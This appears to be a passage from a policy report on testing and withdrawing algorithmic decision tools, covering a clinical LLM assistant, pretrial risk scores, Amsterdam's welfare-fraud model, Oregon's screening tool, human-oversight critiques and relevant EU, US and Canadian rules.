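The tool therefore seems to have changed decisions, but the trial did not show that patients benefited. It was too small to rule out a benefit, because it could reliably have detected only a halving of treatment failures. Coaching clinicians to follow more alerts would be premature until a larger study, or one of patients at higher risk, shows that the changed decisions help.

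The comparison group may also have been unusual, because the trial assigned clinicians afresh and perhaps half of those without the tool had been using it until that week. If they had learned from it, the trial would understate the tool's benefit. Korom and colleagues had found signs of such learning. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, and hardly changed among the others. But the clinicians with the tool may just have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red result.

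### Whether asking for reasons pushes staff to comply

Requiring users to give a reason is meant to make them compare the output with the case in front of them. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) suggests adding short questions or a checklist to the screen for doctors who might rely too heavily on an output such as a prediction of a patient's survival. The paper does not test this design.

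The objection to requiring a written reason for refusing a recommendation is that users will agree with the tool to avoid the extra work. Some Allegheny screeners admitted they were tempted to do this. Fear of blame could also push users to agree. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* gives the example of a doctor who orders a test because missing a serious illness would feel worse after the algorithm had recommended the test. Having to give a written reason for refusing would presumably make that doctor even more nervous.

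Many users still override advice when they have to give a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended medicines for high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, and when they accepted the order that the alert had preselected, they signed it only about a third of the time. Their most common reasons for overriding were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which suggests that they had read the advice. However, they could pick an acceptable reason from a list with one click, so the reasons they gave may not be their real ones. The study also doesn't show how many alerts they would have overridden without having to pick a reason.

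Extra steps can push users towards the tool's output or away from it. In Allegheny, disagreeing with the tool took more work than agreeing. At Penda, agreeing took more work, because a clinician could acknowledge a red alert and carry on, but following it meant changing the notes and perhaps the plan. Users are likely to choose the easier option more often, so the form should require about the same effort to agree as to disagree.

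More compliance can also be good. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where letting merchants override demand forecasts did harm on average. The merchants' knowledge seemed more valuable for products the computer had little past data on. At Penda, family doctors rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only 20% of them and ignored 23%.

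But the older version of Penda's tool shows the danger of pushing compliance too hard. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, yet 67 of the tool's 115 actively harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, as the later review suggests, an audit of that size would find none only about once in 3,000 times, so the auditors probably used a more lenient standard or the tool had changed. An organisation should have outsiders check the alerts before it ranks staff by how many they resolve.

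An agency could easily test whether requiring staff to explain their disagreements with a tool makes them think or pushes them to comply. It could randomly assign staff to give reasons only when they disagree, in a sample of all cases, or never, and then compare how often each group follows right and wrong outputs. If the first group follows more of both than the other groups, the requirement is pushing staff to comply. If it follows more right outputs and fewer wrong ones, the requirement is making them think.

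### Why every correction needs a retest

A changed display or procedure is a new intervention, so results from the old version don't apply to it. If the model hasn't changed, its accuracy on past cases stays the same, but people may respond differently to the same output.

Suppose a hospital's system gives 100 alerts a week, of which 40 are correct, and nurses act on 30% of them, right or wrong. They therefore act on 12 correct alerts. The hospital then raises the threshold, which leaves 50 alerts, 35 of them correct. If nurses still act on 30%, the number of correct alerts they act on falls to 10 or 11. If they now trust the alerts more and act on 60%, it rises to 21. The old results don't show which will happen. Raji and Liu model this kind of shift.

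The two studies of AI Consult used different procedures, and each result applies only to the procedure tested. Penda coached and ranked the clinicians in the 2025 study, while the later trial added no incentives to use the tool. The trial found no clear effect on patients, but that doesn't show what effect AI Consult would have with coaching, or with a newer model than GPT-4o.

A small change, such as a new label, may need only a comprehension test and a review of a few weeks of decisions. A new threshold, default or order of steps calls for a randomised comparison of the old and new versions. It helps to include a group for whom the system records the output without showing it. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* used this design for patients with acute kidney injury, logging silent alerts for the comparison group. Someone should still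 monitor the hidden outputs for emergencies. In the 2025 Penda study, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see.

Each retest should also check whether the change has caused the opposite mistake. A change that makes staff pay attention to a tool they had ignored may also make them follow its errors, and one that makes them sceptical may lead them to reject good advice. The agency should finish adjusting the new version before it starts measuring, as Penda mostly did by treating the first month as a trial run. It should measure again some months later, because staff may read a screen carefully only while it is new.

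## Deciding whether to restrict, suspend or withdraw a tool

If a test finds a problem that corrections have failed to fix, or that no correction would fix, the organisation has to decide whether to keep the tool. It can restrict the tool by showing the output in only some cases, suspend it while somebody investigates, or withdraw it permanently. By the time results arrive, managers have often spent money on the tool and defended it in public, so they can easily treat an unclear result as a reason to carry on. The organisation can guard against this by writing down, before the test, what it will do about each possible result.

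### What to settle in advance

Before the trial, the agency should decide the smallest improvement that would justify the tool's expense, the staff time it takes and its intrusion into people's lives. Whether a trial detects an improvement depends partly on the number of cases, so a very large trial can detect one too small to matter and a small trial can miss one that is large enough. Setting the threshold beforehand lets the agency work out how many cases the trial needs and makes it harder for anyone to lower the threshold afterwards.

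It should also decide how much harm would lead it to stop the tool. It can accept weaker evidence for harm than for benefit, because if the tool seems to be hurting people, waiting months for a statistically significant result could hurt many more. It should stop a tool without any statistics if it finds certain problems, such as staff seeing scores the model never produced, as they did in Allegheny County.

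The person who makes the decision shouldn't be the project's manager or anyone else whose budget depends on the tool. Any supervisor should be able to switch off the output when something looks broken, but someone senior outside the project should have to approve switching it back on.

An agency that suspends or withdraws a tool also needs another way to make the decisions. Returning to the earlier process works only if staff remember it, and people hired since the launch may never have worked without the tool. An agency can hide the output in a small share of cases all year round, which gives everyone some practice in deciding without it and provides a comparison group.

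Finally, the agency needs a procedure for reopening decisions. Suppose a fault produced wrong recommendations in 500 cases and staff followed 350 of them. The agency should review those 350 first, starting with any that are still doing harm, such as a refused benefit. The reviewer should be someone who didn't make the original decision and can't see the old output. The agency should also tell the people affected, since they may know of losses that aren't in the file.

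Reopening past decisions is harder when a tool worked as designed but did no good, because nobody can identify which decisions it made worse. In that case, the agency can offer a new decision to anyone still affected by the old one.

### A rule for an invented welfare office

Suppose a welfare office investigates 100 of every 1,000 benefit claims because its staff can't manage more. About 60 of those 100 investigations are needless because they find nothing wrong. To test a tool that recommends which claims to investigate, the office randomly chooses whether staff see the recommendation for each claim. It still investigates 100 of every 1,000 claims in both groups, so each reduction of one in needless investigations means one more investigation that finds a faulty claim.

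Before the trial, the office adopts this rule:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| After 300 investigations in each group, the needless share is at least 10 percentage points lower with the tool, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero | Keep the tool and test it again in a year |
| The 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of 10 points or more | Withdraw the tool |
| Neither of these | Continue to 900 investigations in each group, then withdraw the tool unless it meets the condition for keeping it |
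| At any monthly check with at least 100 investigations in each group, the needless share is at least 10 points higher with the tool | Suspend the tool and look for the cause |
| Staff see outputs that the model did not produce | Suspend the tool the same day and review the affected claims |

After 300 investigations in each group, 60% were needless without the tool and 53% with it. This is a fall of 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 15. The tool might have no effect, or it might be well worth having, so under the rule the office continues the trial.

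After 900 investigations in each group, the shares are 60% and 56%. The fall is now 4 points, and the interval runs from a rise of about 1 to a fall of about 9. The office withdraws the tool because it had already decided that a small improvement wouldn't justify the cost, though supporters could fairly say that the tool probably helps a little.

Under this rule, a useless tool would pass after 300 investigations less than 1% of the time, but a tool that lowered the needless share by exactly 10 points would pass at that stage only about half the time. The first monthly check would suspend a harmless tool about 7% of the time, and the chance of a mistaken suspension would grow over several months of checks. That risk seems reasonable because the checks can catch a harmful tool early and a suspension is easy to reverse.

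An agency could reasonably choose to keep a cheap, harmless tool if the result is inconclusive, but it should make that choice before anyone knows whom the choice will favour. Otherwise whatever is already in place usually stays, as seems to have happened in Dane County.

### Dane County kept the tool

Dane County originally planned to use evidence to decide whether to keep using the assessment. When the programme was being set up, The Madison Times reported that the Arnold Foundation would fund it for 21 months, after which the county would know enough to decide.

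The county expanded its use of the PSA before it had the trial's final results. In a memo dated 20 December 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The memo cites no finding from the trial as a reason, and presents the change as following two and a half years of randomisation. Clark-Bernhardt also promised that a committee would review the Decision Making Framework and look into racial equity in 2020. A timeline by MDRC (2023), a research organisation, shows that caseworkers who supervise people before trial also got the scores.

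The researchers began receiving data for the final analysis only after a two-year follow-up, and they reported in January 2024. At the trial's pace of roughly 1,900 cases a year, judges would have seen the printout in about 7,500 hearings by then, though the pandemic probably reduced the number. The county could have continued to randomise while it waited, which would have taken few extra resources and produced a larger trial. Instead, it gave every judge the printout, which left no comparison group.

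In their final report, Danser and colleagues found no detectable benefit or harm. In a press release, Dane County's justice council (Dane County CJC, 2024) invited the public to hear the results but didn't say what the county would do about them. The county does not appear to have announced since then that it would keep, change or drop the PSA because of the trial. According to WisPolitics' *Dane County selected for strategic pretrial planning project*, a national programme later chose the county for 12 months of help reviewing its pretrial system, which may lead to a decision.

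After a null result like this one, a county would keep the PSA if it drops tools only for doing harm, but not if it requires them to do good. The case for dropping it is somewhat stronger than the lack of detectable harm suggests, because the printout moved some people with high scores from a signature bond to cash bail. Those people had to find money, and the trial detected no fall in arrests to offset this burden. The county could also restrict the tool, for instance by using the printout only to recommend signature bonds, but it would need to test that version too.

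### Amsterdam ended its pilot

Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check on live applications and abandoned it within months. City staff already screened benefit applications and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Smart Check was meant to take over the screening. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to score each application, and flagged those that scored above 0.56.

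Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, describes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* how the city tested its model before the pilot. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens.

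The choice of measure mattered a great deal. These are Lighthouse's figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, and harsher on everyone else by the other measures. Amsterdam chose its measure in advance and said this was to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed the weight of past cases in the training data until the gap between nationalities almost disappeared.

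The live pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, although Lighthouse says it began in June. The model processed 1,582 applications and flagged 408. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), one employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Applications without a flag went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them to the investigators.

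The accounts disagree about how well the model did. The city says the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse says investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding an application that warranted investigation barely changed. It also found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that the gap between nationalities had reversed, so that Dutch applicants now fared worse.

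One problem is that the pilot had no proper comparison group. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city couldn't compare the two. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished magazine story from the same investigation, says a person reviewed each application at the same time. The register entry fits Lighthouse's account better, since it doesn't describe anyone screening every application without the model. The city could have settled most of the argument about performance by sending a random half of the applications through the old process.

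Even then, it could not have learned much about bias. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, the 95% confidence interval around the 22% figure would run from 6% less likely to 58% more likely. The apparent bias against women could therefore be due to chance. The city would have needed more than 11,000 applications to measure the ratio to within about 10% either way. The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months, but that would have added only about 4,000 to 5,000 applications at the pilot's pace.

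In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because, according to the city, it could not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination with certainty. Earlier that month Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had recommended stopping. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown the model was useful enough to justify the risk. In March 2022, before the pilot began, a council of benefit recipients and their representatives had asked the city to stop. The city council agreed to the alderman's decision in April 2024.

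Stopping was defensible because the city had aimed to investigate fewer people but couldn't show convincingly that it had, and its mistakes would have fallen on poor people. The decision also came from a politician who could overrule the project team, several of whom wanted to carry on. But no finite test can rule out discrimination with certainty, so a rule requiring certainty would stop every tool and every human procedure. A usable rule would set the largest gap between groups that the city would accept and how sure it had to be that the true gap was smaller.

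Amsterdam could also have fixed one of the faults by raising the cut-off for flagging cases. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was too low because more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but Amsterdam would still not have known why the bias changed direction.

### Oregon replaced its tool without publishing a test

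Oregon's child-protection hotline stopped using its Safety at Screening tool at the end of June 2022. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the agency told staff by email that the decision followed "extensive analysis" and would reduce disparities in which families it investigated. A spokesman added that the tool couldn't be used with the state's new Structured Decision Making screening process. He declined to elaborate on the reasons or the disparities.

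The announcement came a few weeks after an Associated Press report on racial disparities in the Allegheny tool, which had inspired Oregon's. Senator Ron Wyden had also asked the agency about racial bias. The report and Wyden's inquiry may have influenced the decision, but the agency did not say so. It also did not cite a field test. Because it never described its "extensive analysis", outsiders cannot tell whether the tool had done harm or simply didn't fit the new procedure.

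The way the tool was launched had made it hard to test well. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief* describes how 11 screeners in two districts tried the tool from December 2018 to mid-February 2019 and helped shape the policy and training. The brief mentions no comparison group. The state was merging its local hotlines at the same time, and the new central hotline had to hire about 70% of its staff from outside child welfare. The agency admitted that it might be hard to identify the effect of any one change.

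It did list the outcomes it expected by December 2019. Staff would assign fewer low-scoring reports for investigation and more high-scoring ones, fewer families would be reported again within two years of staff closing a report about them, and placements of children of colour would become less disproportionate. But the list didn't say how large these changes should be or what they would be compared with, so no result could clearly have counted as a failure. The first two outcomes measure only whether staff follow the score. By 2022 many screeners had learned the job with the tool, so deciding without it would have been new to them.

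Oregon has treated a second tool differently. The tool was meant to help decide when children in foster care could go home, but the agency had paused its pilot by 2022 because the data were inadequate. Oregon Department of Human Services (2025) told legislators that the pilot had produced feedback and that researchers were still refining the tool. It also cited a peer-reviewed article on the tool's fairness correction. Peer review can find mistakes in the calculation, but it can't show what caseworkers would do with the result.

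### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All three organisations could say that a person made the final decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that this defence can make things worse. Green, who also ran the online experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to depart from a tool's advice, and others require meaningful human involvement.

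He finds two flaws in these policies. First, they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the vast majority of the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Second, and as a result, they can legitimise flawed tools, because officials who believe a person will catch the errors feel safe adopting a tool they would otherwise have rejected. When the tool then hurts someone, the vendor and the officials who bought it can blame the employee who signed the decision.

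Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The register entry for Smart Check states that there is "meaningful human intervention" and lists training and written instructions against automation bias. It gives no evidence that staff who completed the training and followed the instructions could recognise a wrong flag. An agency could get that evidence by inserting test cases with right and wrong outputs, or by comparing staff's decisions on flagged applications with those of colleagues who can't see the flag.

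Green's claim about the evidence goes further than the field studies support. Allegheny's screeners often investigated families whose displayed scores were wrongly low, although they may never have noticed the errors. The Dane County judge imposed cash bail needlessly in fewer cases than if the PSA's recommendations had simply been followed. But Green's proposal is justified even if oversight fails only in some places, because an agency then can't assume that its own oversight works.

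An agency can't fully show how staff will oversee a tool until they use it on real cases, because laboratory tests and silent running leave out much of what matters. Some live use therefore has to come before full evidence of oversight, and Green's requirement makes most sense if the public approves a limited trial first and wider use later.

### Testing the alternative as well

One objection to Green is that people also make mistakes without an algorithm. An agency that requires evidence only for the tool may reject it and return to something worse.

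Amsterdam had unusually good evidence on this point because it tested its caseworkers for bias as well as the model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. In the Pulitzer Center's story, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, says that stopping was "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by mid-2025 it had postponed it several times.

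One reason to hold a new tool to a higher standard than caseworkers is that a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every case, while a careless caseworker affects only some. Another is that people may find it easier to argue with a caseworker than with a score. But a model is easier to correct. Amsterdam could retrain Smart Check by changing the weights in a dataset, but could hardly change the habits of its whole staff that way. An unwarranted investigation is also no less harmful to an applicant when a caseworker orders it.

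It is probably fairest to put the burden of proof on a tool's proponents before launch, but to judge the procedures with and without the tool by the same measures when deciding whether to withdraw it. The invented welfare office made this comparison and learned that its tool wasn't worth keeping, and also that 60% of its unaided investigations find nothing. Withdrawing the tool won't lower that percentage, so the office should look for another way to do so.

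Oregon's case is similar because Structured Decision Making is itself a set of standard assessments that guide staff towards a decision. Staff can misread it or follow it by habit, as they can with a score. The agency expected it to produce better and more racially equitable decisions, but checking whether it did would require comparing decisions and outcomes.

### What the law requires agencies to test

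Laws on automated decisions, discussed earlier, mostly ask whether a person was meaningfully involved. Three official texts set out what an organisation has to do while it uses a tool:

| Text | What it requires of the people involved | What it requires the organisation to test or monitor |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support, and the system's design must let them understand, override and stop it | How the system operates, following the provider's instructions |
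| US memorandum M-25-21 | Operators need adequate training, and agencies must provide suitable human oversight | Performance before launch in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes, then performance and harmful effects during use |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A person must make the final decision at the two higher of four impact levels | Data for unintended bias before launch, then the system's outcomes |

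None of these directly requires an organisation to measure how often users follow wrong outputs, or how their decisions would differ without the tool. The American memorandum probably comes closest, because real-world outcomes depend on what users do, but an agency could still try to satisfy it mainly with figures on the model's performance. Canada's rule on final decisions most clearly requires only a human's presence, since it doesn't require evidence that the person improves the decision. Monitoring outcomes, which the Directive separately requires, might show that the person doesn't improve it.

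The EU's rules fall somewhere between these. Article 14 names automation bias and requires high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can stay aware of that bias, interpret the output correctly and disregard it. A provider could hardly be confident of meeting those aims without watching people use the system, but the article doesn't require such a test. For some uses of remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong matches the two people catch.

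Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign competent overseers and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A 2026 amendment moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as some medical devices.

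The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies had a year to put its minimum practices in place, and they must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it wouldn't have covered the Dane County court or Oregon's state hotline. Canada's Directive likewise applies only to federal institutions.

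These duties to stop using a tool apply to danger or non-compliance. None of the three texts clearly requires an organisation to withdraw a tool because a sound trial found no benefit, so an agency that wants to withdraw tools after results like Dane County's has to write that rule itself.
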